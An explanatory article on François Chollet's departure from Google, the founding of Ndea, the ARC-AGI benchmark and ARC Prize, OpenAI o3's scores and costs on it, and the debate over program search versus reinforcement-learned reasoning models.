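# François Chollet's departure from Google and the founding of Ndea, November 2024 to early 2025

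## Leaving Google, the ARC-AGI test and the launch of Ndea

François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who created Keras, a library for building neural networks, and ARC-AGI, a test of how well a machine solves unfamiliar problems. Google announced his departure on 13 November 2024, after about ten years at the company. On 15 January 2025, he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched Ndea, a laboratory that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chollet defines AGI as a system that can learn any new task as efficiently as a person. Many others define it as a system that can do most human work, so people can disagree about how close a machine is to AGI even when they agree on what it can do.

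### The departure

Keras, which Chollet released in 2015, lets a programmer assemble a neural network in Python from ready-made parts and leaves the underlying arithmetic to a lower-level framework. Keras 3, the current version when he left Google, works with TensorFlow, JAX and PyTorch. In *Farewell and thank you for the continued partnership, Francois Chollet!*, two Google vice presidents, Jia and Amatriain (2024), wrote that Keras had more than two million users and that the products running on it included Waymo's self-driving cars and the recommendations on YouTube, Netflix and Spotify.

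Jia and Amatriain wrote that Chollet would keep contributing to Keras and overseeing its roadmap from outside Google. Jeff Carpenter took charge of the team inside the company, according to Neowin's *Google loses yet another AI pioneer as Keras creator leaves*.

Chollet said little about why he was leaving. He wrote on X that he was starting a company with a friend, and while answering questions on the forum Hacker News that month, he added that no rival such as Anthropic had poached him. He did not say in either place why he could not pursue the idea at Google. The closest he came to a complaint was about a 2018 decision by the leaders of Google's TensorFlow team to merge Keras into their framework. Chollet was several grades below them and had no say. He told the forum that Keras would probably have fared better on its own, but that keeping it independent would have meant quitting. He also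 called separating the two again in 2023 one of his favourite projects, so the merger is a weak explanation for his resignation a year later.

He more likely left because he wanted to work full time on general intelligence. His research on the subject had been a side project at Google, as The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns* pointed out, but it would be Ndea's main business. That research began with a paper and a set of puzzles.

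### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task contains usually about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then gets one more input grid and has to produce the matching output. The answer counts only if every cell is right.

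Greg Kamradt, who later helped to run a competition on the test, gives a sample task in *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me*, which also recounts how the competition began. He offers a single hint, to look at where the yellow fills in. In a task of this kind, green lines cross a black grid, and some of them form closed loops. In each example output, the cells inside the closed loops have turned yellow, and the lines that don't close are unchanged. Most people see the rule within seconds and can colour in a new grid. The next task might involve mirroring a shape or counting objects, where skill at filling loops wouldn't help.

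The test is built this way because of how Chollet defines intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers had been measuring skill at particular tasks, such as board games, and mistaking it for intelligence. A developer can give a program almost any level of skill at a known task by writing knowledge of the task into it or by supplying enough training data. Kamradt's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have played checkers.

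Chollet proposed to define intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Take two systems that start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that nobody told them about in advance. The one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. His formal version borrows from algorithmic information theory, which measures how much information something holds by the length of the shortest program that produces it. It weighs these quantities for each task:

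- *Priors*: the knowledge relevant to the task that the system had before it started.
- *Experience*: the relevant information it takes in while practising.
- *Generalization difficulty*: the share of a full solution that the shortest solution to the practice examples leaves unexplained.

A system's score on a task rises with generalization difficulty and falls with the sum of the system's priors and experience. Chollet averages these scores over a stated range of tasks. A machine that has stored the answers beforehand has very large priors, so it scores low no matter how many answers it gets right.

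A test of intelligence in this sense therefore needs tasks that neither the machine nor its developers have seen. Developers who know the tasks can program the solutions or train the machine on thousands of near copies, and the score then reflects their ingenuity. The test must also avoid favouring people, who bring a lifetime of learning, so Chollet kept words, arrows and other learned symbols out of the grids. He allowed only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge: a sense of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

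Chollet did not present this as the one true definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on rival definitions of AGI, warns that the skill-acquisition approach may tie general intelligence to one class of abstraction puzzle and end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. In a January 2025 remark reproduced on Willison's weblog, Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic test of its kind. He wrote that failing it meant a near-total inability to adapt, whereas passing it meant only that a system had some fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether systems that solve a task can reuse the rule they found, reports that reasoning models had nearly saturated the test by September 2026.

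Because secrecy matters so much, the tasks come in four sets, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, describe.

| Set | Tasks | Who sees them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Anyone | Learning the format |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Anyone | Developers' own trials |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | The organisers, and companies whose models take the test | Testing commercial models |
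| Private evaluation | 100 | The organisers | Scoring the prize competition |

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their makers' servers, so testers have to send the tasks there and cannot be sure that no copy remains. Entrants to the prize competition instead submit their programs, which run without an internet connection.

Even the private set has known faults, which Knoop listed when he announced the 2024 results for ARC Prize (2024). The set had not changed since 2019, and around 10,000 submissions had by then given competitors indirect information about its 100 tasks. The teams in the first competition, in 2020, had all relied on some form of brute-force search and together had solved 49 of the tasks. Knoop concluded that a large part of the test carried little information about general intelligence. He also suspected that the sets differed in difficulty, which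 makes it risky to compare scores across them.

### ARC Prize 2024

In its first four years, the test attracted few people and scores rose slowly. The winner in 2020 solved 20% of the private tasks, and the joint winners in 2023 solved 30%, according to ARC Prize's own history. Early in 2024, Knoop decided that the test deserved far more attention. With Chollet's agreement, he recruited Kamradt and Bryan Landers to run a competition. ARC Prize opened in June 2024 with $1 million in prizes, including $600,000 for a team that reached 85% on the private set and published its code.

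Besides promoting the puzzle, Knoop and Chollet wanted to test a thesis. They believed that progress towards AGI had stalled because every leading company was building large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They argued that larger models trained on more text would not be enough and that the field needed new ideas.

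1,430 teams sent in 17,789 entries, and the best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5%. No team came near the 85% needed for the grand prize, so it went unclaimed. MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, chose not to publish its code and forfeited its place. First prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

Commercial models did far worse when the organisers gave them the puzzles directly. On the semi-private set, OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary LLM, solved 5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14%. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 18%. It was an early reasoning model, meaning an LLM with further training to write out long intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. ARC Prize reported these figures in early December 2024. The test had remained unsolved after five months of attempts, which Knoop took as strong evidence that the solution did not yet exist. Later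 that month OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with more computing power.

The successful entrants used two main methods. One was program synthesis, the automatic search for a computer program that reproduces a given set of examples. For the loops and the yellow cells, the search tries combinations of simple operations until it finds a program that turns every example input into its output, then runs that program on the new grid. The number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length that trying them all works only for simple rules. Some teams therefore used a neural network to suggest which programs to try first. Chollet and Knoop later chose this method, called deep learning-guided program synthesis, for Ndea.

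The other method was test-time training, in which an LLM adjusts its internal settings using the task's few examples, then predicts the output grid directly instead of writing a program. Knoop noted that the two methods tended to solve different tasks, so combining them raised scores further. However, MindsAI and the ARChitects both earned their places through test-time training. The competition results supported the founders' claim that plain LLMs were not enough, but did not show that program synthesis was clearly better than other ways of adapting a model to a new task.

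It also reopened the question of skill gained by training on large amounts of data. A participant in the Hacker News discussion complained that MindsAI had trained its model on millions of ARC-like tasks, against the purpose of the contest. Replying to a similar question, Chollet called mass-producing practice tasks a "rather uninteresting" approach. He said it could work only on fairly simple puzzles, because the chance of generating a sophisticated one that also appears in the test is very low. He promised that a second version of the test would resist the tactic better.

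On 8 January 2025 the organisers turned the competition into a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation. Kamradt became its president and joined the two founders, Chollet and Knoop, on the board. The founders wrote in the announcement (ARC Prize, 2025) that they had paid for everything themselves until then. McKay (2025) reported in *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* that the foundation planned to start raising donations that month.

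### Ndea

A week later the founders also launched Ndea, a laboratory whose method competes with the models their foundation scores. This is a reason to read their commentary on rival systems with some care. It matters less for the scores, because an answer grid is either right or wrong.

Planning for Ndea probably began before Chollet left Google. The company's X account dates from October 2024, and *Ndea*, a profile by the American start-up investor Y Combinator, gives 2024 as the founding year. Knoop stepped down as head of AI at Zapier to join Ndea but kept his seat on Zapier's board, according to SiliconANGLE's *François Chollet reveals he’s leading a new startup* (2025).

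The name Ndea sounds like "idea" with an n in front. It comes from two Greek words, which the founders define as intuitive understanding (*ennoia*) and logical reasoning (*dianoia*). In their launch statement, they connect the first with deep learning, which is good at recognising patterns, and the second with program synthesis. They consider the two equally important and think most large laboratories treat program synthesis as a minor component.

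The founders see AGI as a means to faster science. They want to compress the next hundred years of scientific progress into fifty, or perhaps ten, and they describe the company as a factory for inventing and commercialising new ideas. In their statement, they list drug discovery, energy and robotics as fields that would benefit, but say they are more excited by discoveries nobody can yet imagine. They named no product or date. Although the company was hiring at the time, they put their chance of success at "low, but not zero".

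Ndea recruited from the start for a small team that works remotely from several countries. It was still hiring in February 2026, when it advertised for a specialist in guiding program search. By then it had a team of 15 and had joined Y Combinator's Winter 2026 batch, a year after its launch. Judging by its posts on X, its public output in the first half of 2026 was largely a podcast in which researchers discuss papers on program synthesis. In April Chollet said the company was trying to build an alternative to deep learning, which he called "symbolic descent".

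Little is known about Ndea's funding. On launch day, SiliconANGLE could not establish whether the company had raised any money. Y Combinator normally invests in the companies it admits, but its profile of Ndea does not include an amount.

Ndea's launch statement, its Y Combinator profile and its posts on X from January to June 2026 contain no safety policy and mention no safety team. Two months before the launch, Chollet wrote on Hacker News that AGI could present risks, as any powerful technology does, but that he expected no runaway growth in machine intelligence. He wrote that intelligence without autonomy or a body is "just a tool in human hands".

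## How OpenAI's o3 scored on ARC-AGI and what the score showed

On 20 December 2024, five weeks after Google announced Chollet's departure, ARC Prize reported that an unreleased OpenAI reasoning model called o3 had solved most of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize now calls that model o3-preview, because OpenAI released a different model as o3 in April 2025.

### The scores

OpenAI invited ARC Prize to announce the results on the last day of a series of product broadcasts, and Chollet wrote them up in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize tested o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. At OpenAI's direction, it used two settings. The low setting allowed six attempts, or samples, per task, and the high setting allowed 1,024.

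| Task set | Low setting (6 samples) | High setting (1,024 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |

OpenAI did not explain how it turned many attempts into one answer. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), published the next day, Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, assumed that it submitted the most common answer. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) interprets the samples the same way.

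On the semi-private set, GPT-4o had scored 5%. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model before o3, scored 20.5%, 31% or 35% depending on how long it reasoned, according to ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). o3's lead was smaller over systems that people had built around ordinary models. Ryan Greenblatt had reached 43% by having GPT-4o write about 2,000 short programs per task and checking each one against the examples. The best earlier entry, by Jeremy Berman, had scored 53.6%. At the low setting, o3-preview beat that by 22 points, about as much as the top score on the private set had risen during the 2024 competition.

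o3-preview also did better than the average person in the largest human study. LeGris and colleagues, in *H-ARC* (2024), gave 1,729 online workers five tasks each, with three tries per task. The workers averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation set. However, 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one worker, so people had solved most of the 34 public tasks that o3-preview failed at the high setting.

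### The cost

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens. On the semi-private set, o3 used 33.5 million tokens at the low setting, or 335,000 a task, and 5.7 billion at the high setting, or 57 million a task. At the high setting, it made about 170 times as many attempts and scored 11.8 points higher. It didn't reason for longer per attempt, since attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens at both settings.

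Converting tokens into dollars was harder, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. ARC Prize used the prices of related models and changed its estimate twice:

- In January 2025, it put the cost at about $20 a task for the low setting and $3,400 for the high one. Those figures match the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1.
- In March 2025, it switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive model. The estimate for the high setting rose to about $30,000 a task, as Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported.
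- In December 2025, it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. That makes $26 a task for the low setting and $4,560 for the high one, or $456,000 for all 100 tasks.

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task. At the latest prices, o3-preview cost about five times as much per task at its low setting and about 900 times as much at its high setting.

The choice of price also affected the model's ranking. ARC Prize put the 75.7% score first on its public leaderboard, which allowed entrants to spend up to $10,000 on the semi-private and public sets together. The low-setting runs on the two sets used 144.5 million tokens, which would cost about $8,700 at o1's price, within the limit, but $11,560 at o3-pro's.

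### Chollet's verdict

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and a qualitative change from earlier LLMs. He wrote that o3-preview could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and that it arguably came close to human performance on this kind of puzzle. He told readers to revise their intuitions about what AI could do. This was a marked change from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which had predicted three months earlier that systems like o1 would still struggle with problems that call for entirely new reasoning.

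Chollet did not think computing power alone explained o3's score, because no amount of it would have produced the same results from GPT-4. Greenblatt had used extra computation to get an older model to 43%, but nobody had got one to 75%. Chollet took the result as support for the competition's thesis that larger LLMs alone would not be enough.

Chollet did not consider o3-preview to be AGI. He had never meant ARC-AGI as a decisive test for AGI, and the model failed some very easy tasks, which he took as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, highlighted one failed task, in which the solver has to draw a line between single blue squares and color blue every rectangle that the line crosses.

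Chollet also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He expected the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, to show that such tasks still existed. His criterion follows from his own definition of AGI, so people who define AGI by the work a system can do have little reason to accept it.

The result did not win the grand prize, even though 87.5% is above the required 85%. Prize entries must solve the private set offline, on one graphics processor, within 12 hours. Chollet and colleagues put the cost of that much computation at about $10 per entry, or 10 cents a task. o3-preview ran on OpenAI's servers and cost far more, and OpenAI did not publish the model's code.

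### Objections to the result

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks, and gave no further details. ARC Prize did not test a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped. The rules allowed it, since the set is meant for training, and leading entrants in the 2024 competition had trained on far more material of this kind. But part of o3's gain over o1 may come from familiarity with the puzzles.

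Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, raised a similar concern in *New Scientist*'s *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*. He called the score a very impressive leap but said nobody could judge it properly without knowing more about how the model worked. He wanted to see an open-source replication first.

Mitchell's main complaint was about computation. She wrote on Bluesky that solving the tasks by brute force defeated the purpose of the test. In her essay the next day, she withdrew the term "brute force" because a trained network guides each attempt, and called the process heuristic search instead. She still thought that a good solver should need little training on the puzzles and little computation to solve one. In her view, o3-preview and the 2024 prize winners had both departed from that idea. Chollet's 2019 formula for intelligence counts prior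 knowledge and practice but not computation, so by his measure the undisclosed effect of o3-preview's training is a more serious problem than the cost of its computation.

In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pfister and Jud wrote that they believed o3 had succeeded by trying huge numbers of combinations of basic operations. This works on ARC-AGI-1 because a solver can check each candidate rule against the examples. Most problems outside the test don't come with a ready-made set of operations or a way to check an answer in advance, so Pfister and Jud concluded that this method could not lead to AGI.

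They are right about the structure of the test, but the scores don't fit mass trial and error very well. With six attempts per task, o3-preview scored 75.7%. Chollet and colleagues had estimated that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%. o3-preview passed 85% with 1,024 attempts per task, although each attempt contained a great deal of reasoning.

Chollet also disclosed that a large combination of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the private set, and he described ARC-AGI-1 as close to saturation. A score above 80% was therefore weaker evidence of a new ability than it would have been a year earlier. But competitors had built those entries specifically for ARC-AGI, and the best of them scored only 55.5% alone, while o3-preview was a single general-purpose model. OpenAI reported that it had also solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of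 very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2%.

Mitchell added that 100 tasks are too few for strong conclusions. With that many tasks, chance alone could shift a score of 75.7% by about eight points in either direction. That is too little to explain o3's lead over o1, and the 400 public tasks gave similar results. But it matters for small differences, such as whether the high setting really passed 85%.

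### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it within a week. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. These settings control how much the model reasons, so they don't correspond to the six and 1,024 samples used in December.

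At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the figure off its leaderboard. Answers that arrived early were more often correct, and the unanswered tasks tended to be ones the model also failed at weaker settings, so the 82% almost certainly overstates the model's performance.

OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from o3-preview. It had less computation available when answering, could take images as input, and had been adapted for chat and other products. Unlike o3-preview, it was not trained directly on ARC-AGI tasks, although its training data probably included some that were online. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, so the drop from 75.7% to 53% does not measure the effect of the training that critics had asked about.

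The 53% score came from a general product with no special preparation, yet it was well above o1's 35% and about equal to Berman's earlier record. A substantial part of the advance therefore did not depend on direct training or on thousands of dollars of computation per task, though the remaining 20 points or so might have.

### Which tasks o3 failed, and why

ARC Prize published the model's answers from the high-setting run and asked researchers to study the failures. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024), the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar sorted the public tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids and found that models' performance depended heavily on size. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks and struggled above roughly 512 cells, while o3-preview coped with up to about 4,096. People's success rates, which he took from the H-ARC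 data, hardly depended on size.

The likely cause is the way the models receive the puzzles. A person sees a picture, but an LLM gets a line of digits, one per cell, row by row, so two cells that touch vertically may be dozens of digits apart. In several failures, o3-preview had clearly found the rule but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

Bober-Irizar tested this explanation on o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, because he had no access to o3. He took 39 tasks that o1-mini could solve and doubled every row and column, which left each task's rule almost unchanged but made the grids four times as large. The model then solved only eight of them.

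Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks have around 1,024 cells, so a model that learns to handle grids of that size can suddenly attempt most of the test. Earlier models' scores may therefore have understated how well they could reason, and the December result may have overstated how much o3 had improved. Still, a general intelligence should be able to handle larger grids, so failing on them is a real weakness, even if it is not the one the test was meant to find.

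Other AI methods available at the time could also solve some of the tasks that o3-preview failed. In *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning*, Drori, Longhitano and colleagues (2025) applied a range of models and techniques to the 34 tasks that o3-preview had failed at the high setting. Together, the methods solved 26.5% of them, or about nine, counting a task as solved if any method got it right.

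A correct grid doesn't prove the model found the intended rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, investigated this with the released o3 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format, each built around one idea such as "inside and outside". The model had to state its rule in words as well as give the answer.

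o3 got 77.1% of the tasks right at its medium setting when the grids were written as digits, while people got 73%. When the researchers also let it run Python code, its accuracy was similar, and about 27% of its correct answers rested on a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. Some of the models' unintended rules relied on the arbitrary numbers that the designers had assigned to the colours.

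The comparison is imperfect because the people saw pictures and might have found the same shortcuts if they had worked from digits. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. When o3 received pictures, its accuracy fell to 5.6% without Python and 29.2% with it. But in the Python runs it stated the intended rule for 40% of the tasks, which supports Bober-Irizar's view that many of the failures come from reading and drawing the grid.

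Later work on other models suggests that a model can find a rule yet fail to apply it reliably. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. They tested models that anyone can download, not o3 or the strongest commercial systems. The most accurate model got 63% of the individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The models' internal representations nevertheless grouped the puzzles by the operation they required, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the rules looked quite different.

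## Whether reasoning models suffice or AI must also search for programs

Chollet and his critics agreed that o3-preview could do something earlier LLMs could not, but they disagreed about how. Chollet thought it searched for a program that fitted each task, which would make it similar to what he wanted to build at Ndea. Others thought OpenAI had simply trained an LLM with much more reinforcement learning. If they were right, developers might make a lot of progress without a separate system for program synthesis.

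### Chollet's explanation of o3

In ARC Prize's write-up of the o3 result, Chollet describes an ordinary LLM as a store of millions of small programs learned from human-written text. A program here is any procedure that turns an input into an output, such as rewriting a sentence in the style of a pirate. A prompt works like a database query, retrieving the matching program, which the model then applies.

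Such a model can be highly skilled and still fail on an easy problem that matches nothing in the store. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) give the example of the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a message by a fixed number of places. They reported that LLMs could decode the shifts that often appear online but failed on unusual ones, whereas a model that had learned the general rule would have handled any shift.

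Chollet argued that to solve a new kind of problem, a system has to combine programs it already has into a new one. He thought ordinary LLMs had plenty of programs but couldn't combine them for a new task, while OpenAI's reasoning models could. In his account, the chain of thought is the new program. For the puzzle with the yellow loops, it might read "find the closed loops, select the cells inside them, colour those cells yellow". The model searches through many such lists of steps, backtracks from those that fail and carries out the one that works.

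Chollet acknowledged that some of this was speculation, because OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. He suggested that the search might resemble Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero uses to explore branching sequences of moves. He presumed that a separate evaluator model guided the search. But by the end of the post, he was stating as fact that o3 worked by "LLM-guided natural language program search". The amount of text seemed to fit this explanation, since a single task could take tens of millions of tokens. Chollet attributed this to the enormous number of paths the model had to explore.

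### The case for a single model

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, had a simpler explanation for the token count. The total covers 1,024 separate attempts, and one model can write an answer of about 56,000 tokens from start to finish. Lambert pointed out that choosing the most common answer then requires no search tree or evaluator. He thought o3 was most likely o1 scaled up, perhaps with a larger underlying model.

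He had once believed that o1 used search. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), published two weeks before the o3 result, he explained how OpenAI could have built o1 without it. Developers give an LLM many problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions or code that has to pass tests. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and a correct answer earns a reward that makes similar chains more likely. When the model keeps failing, another LLM can find where the reasoning went wrong and supply a better next step. Over time the model picks up habits that lead to rewards, including checking its work and changing its approach.

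Lambert had seen a hint of this in Tulu 3, a model he helped train. When his team rewarded only final answers and let the training run longer than useful, the model began writing phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain.

The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the company's models in much the same way. In a post that *o3 oh my* reproduces, he wrote that o1 was "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training. His account is better evidence than an outsider's inference from token counts, but it does not show how OpenAI chose one answer from many attempts.

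Lambert was therefore probably right about the mechanism, but Chollet's main point still holds. A model that writes down a procedure, detects a mistake and tries another is searching in a loose sense, even if it does so within one long piece of text. But reinforcement learning seems to have produced this ability without anyone designing a search, which is awkward for Ndea because more of the same training might produce more of it.

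### Learning without human examples

Chollet saw two differences between o3 and the method he had in mind. One was that o3 wrote its programs in words. A computer can run a symbolic program on an example grid and compare the result with the correct output, but it can't do that with an instruction in English, so another model has to judge the steps, and it may judge wrongly on unfamiliar tasks.

Chollet also thought that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled. Unlike AlphaZero, which can learn a board game on its own, a system that needs experts' reasoning can improve only in subjects where people supply it.

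DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested this second claim a month later when it published two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero. It trained both with reinforcement learning, but only R1 also had supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples.

Knoop compared R1-Zero and R1 for ARC Prize in January 2025. R1-Zero scored 14% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and R1 scored 15.8%. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported 71% for R1-Zero and 76% for R1, compared with about 40% for the LLM they were both built on. R1-Zero used 11,000 tokens per ARC task and R1 used 6,000, so the worked examples in R1's training may have shortened its reasoning more than they improved it.

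Knoop concluded that models don't need human-labelled reasoning in subjects where a computer can check the answers. The results support him. OpenAI had already said, as quoted by Interconnects, that a model trained to improve its own chains of thought could do better than one trained on chains written by people. Chollet was therefore wrong to treat human-labelled reasoning as a basic limit of this kind of model. But R1-Zero scored far below o3-preview's 75.7%, so it did not show that a model could reach that level without human examples, though Knoop expected a larger version to do so.

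He also concluded, on less evidence, that models still need human examples to reason well across many subjects. He noted that o1 did much worse on professional law than on mathematics and logic. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports a similar observation from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that o1 was no better than GPT-4o at tasks such as summarizing text. Both observations suggest that reinforcement learning helps less when answers are hard to check, but they don't show that human examples would solve the problem.

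### How guided program search works

Suppose a grid puzzle needs a program with six steps, and each step is one of 10 operations, such as mirroring the grid or selecting the largest object. There are 10⁶, or one million, possible programs. A computer can run every one on the examples and discard any that gets a cell wrong. But with 12 steps, there are a trillion possible programs. This growth is called combinatorial explosion.

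Ndea wants a neural network to narrow the search. The network would rank the 10 operations by how promising they look, given the examples and the steps chosen so far. If the search keeps only the top three at each of the six steps, it has 729 programs to run instead of a million. But if the network ranks the right operation fourth or lower even once, the search discards the correct program and can't recover it by checking the others. A network that puts the right operation in its top three 95% of the time would keep the correct program in only about 74% of searches, assuming its mistakes are independent. Keeping the top five would be safer but would leave 15,625 programs to run.

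Knoop and Chollet compare this to chess, in which players use intuition to pick a few moves and then calculate only those. Researchers have made the idea work on a smaller scale. An episode of Ndea's podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, covers a 2020 paper in which machine learning removed unhelpful operations before a search began. This improved running time by about 50%, far less than the reduction in the invented example.

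Ndea accepts the difficulty of searching for programs because, according to its launch statement, program synthesis looks for programs that "perfectly explain observed data" and can learn from only a few examples. The *Future of AI* chapter of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, illustrates the advantage with sorting. A neural network needs a huge number of examples to learn to sort five numbers, and it still makes occasional mistakes. It needs retraining to sort ten, whereas a few lines of Python will sort a list of any length.

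Neural networks, however, have the advantage in recognising handwritten digits. A programmer might write thousands of lines of rules and reach 90% accuracy, while a neural network does better with much less effort. Ndea therefore gives the two methods equal weight.

The sorting example shows how well an exact rule generalizes once someone knows it. It is weaker evidence that a search can discover the rule, because the programmer already knows how to sort. A program can also match every example and still be wrong. If the largest object in each of three example grids is also the only red one, "recolour the largest object" and "recolour the red object" both fit, but they may give different results on a fourth grid.

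### Objections and replies

Reasoning models can now write and run code, which undermines Chollet's complaint that their programs are only words. Greenblatt's 2024 system was a simple version of this. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the released o3 to use tools, according to its *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*. Beger and colleagues let o3 run Python in their experiments.

In a March 2026 podcast, Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, Chollet explained why Ndea isn't competing with coding agents. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of the episode, he wants to replace the way machines learn instead of adding another layer to LLMs. He attributes the success of coding agents to tests that clearly show whether their code works. This is a narrower claim than the one he made in 2024. He now has to show only that LLM-based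 systems need too much data and computation to search for programs, not that they cannot do it. Nobody can judge that until Ndea has a system to compare with them.

Pfister and Jud's objection to o3 is that most real problems don't come with a ready-made set of operations. This applies even more directly to Ndea. Chollet's answer is to let the system build its own operations. In a 2025 talk covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he described a library of reusable parts that grows as the system solves more problems.

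If three of the invented puzzle's six steps often occur together, the system can store them as one new operation. The program then has four steps drawn from 11 operations, which cuts the number of candidates from 1,000,000 to 14,641. But a six-step program that doesn't use the new operation is now one of 1,771,561 candidates. The library helps only if the stored operations are useful often enough, or if the network can predict when they aren't needed.

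Chollet expects a fairly small library to be enough for a wide range of problems. He thinks the world's apparent variety comes from recombining relatively few basic patterns, an idea he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis. Even if he is right, a library doesn't remove the other difficulty Pfister and Jud raise, that many problems offer no way to check an answer in advance. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, so this is not a reason to prefer reasoning models.

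A broader objection comes from what the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls the bitter lesson. In the passage that Interconnects quotes, Sutton observes that researchers often build their own knowledge into AI systems. This helps at first, but general methods that use more computation eventually outperform these systems. A list of hand-picked operations looks like this kind of built-in knowledge.

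However, Sutton's general methods are search and learning, and Ndea plans to use both. The objection is therefore strongest if people have to choose the operations, and much weaker if the system learns them. Chollet also points out that developers scaled up basic LLMs about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, while their ARC-AGI-1 scores rose only from 0% to about 10%. That is good evidence against relying on larger LLMs alone, but weak evidence against reinforcement learning, which also benefits from more computation and has raised scores much further.

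### Refinement loops

The 2025 competition gave both sides new evidence. Teams worked on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, which ARC Prize released in March 2025. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, found that the year's main advance was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback on it and uses the feedback to improve it. The systems applied this idea in very different ways:

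- *Words or code*: Berman's system repeatedly rewrote instructions in plain language. Another entrant, Pang, did the same with Python programs and built up a library of useful parts along the way.
- *The network itself*: The winning team, NVARC, used test-time training, which adjusts a neural network to each puzzle. It scored 24% on the private set at a cost of 20 cents a task.
- *A very small network*: The Tiny Recursive Model revises its answer up to 16 times. It has only 7 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, yet it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.
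- *A commercial model*: The company Poetiq built a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a task.

These results show that checking and revising help, but they are much weaker evidence for symbolic programs. None of the top three teams relied mainly on symbolic program search. ARC Prize (2025) also counts a chain of thought as a program in natural language, as Chollet had done with o3. With a definition this broad, almost any reasoning model's success can count as a success for program refinement.

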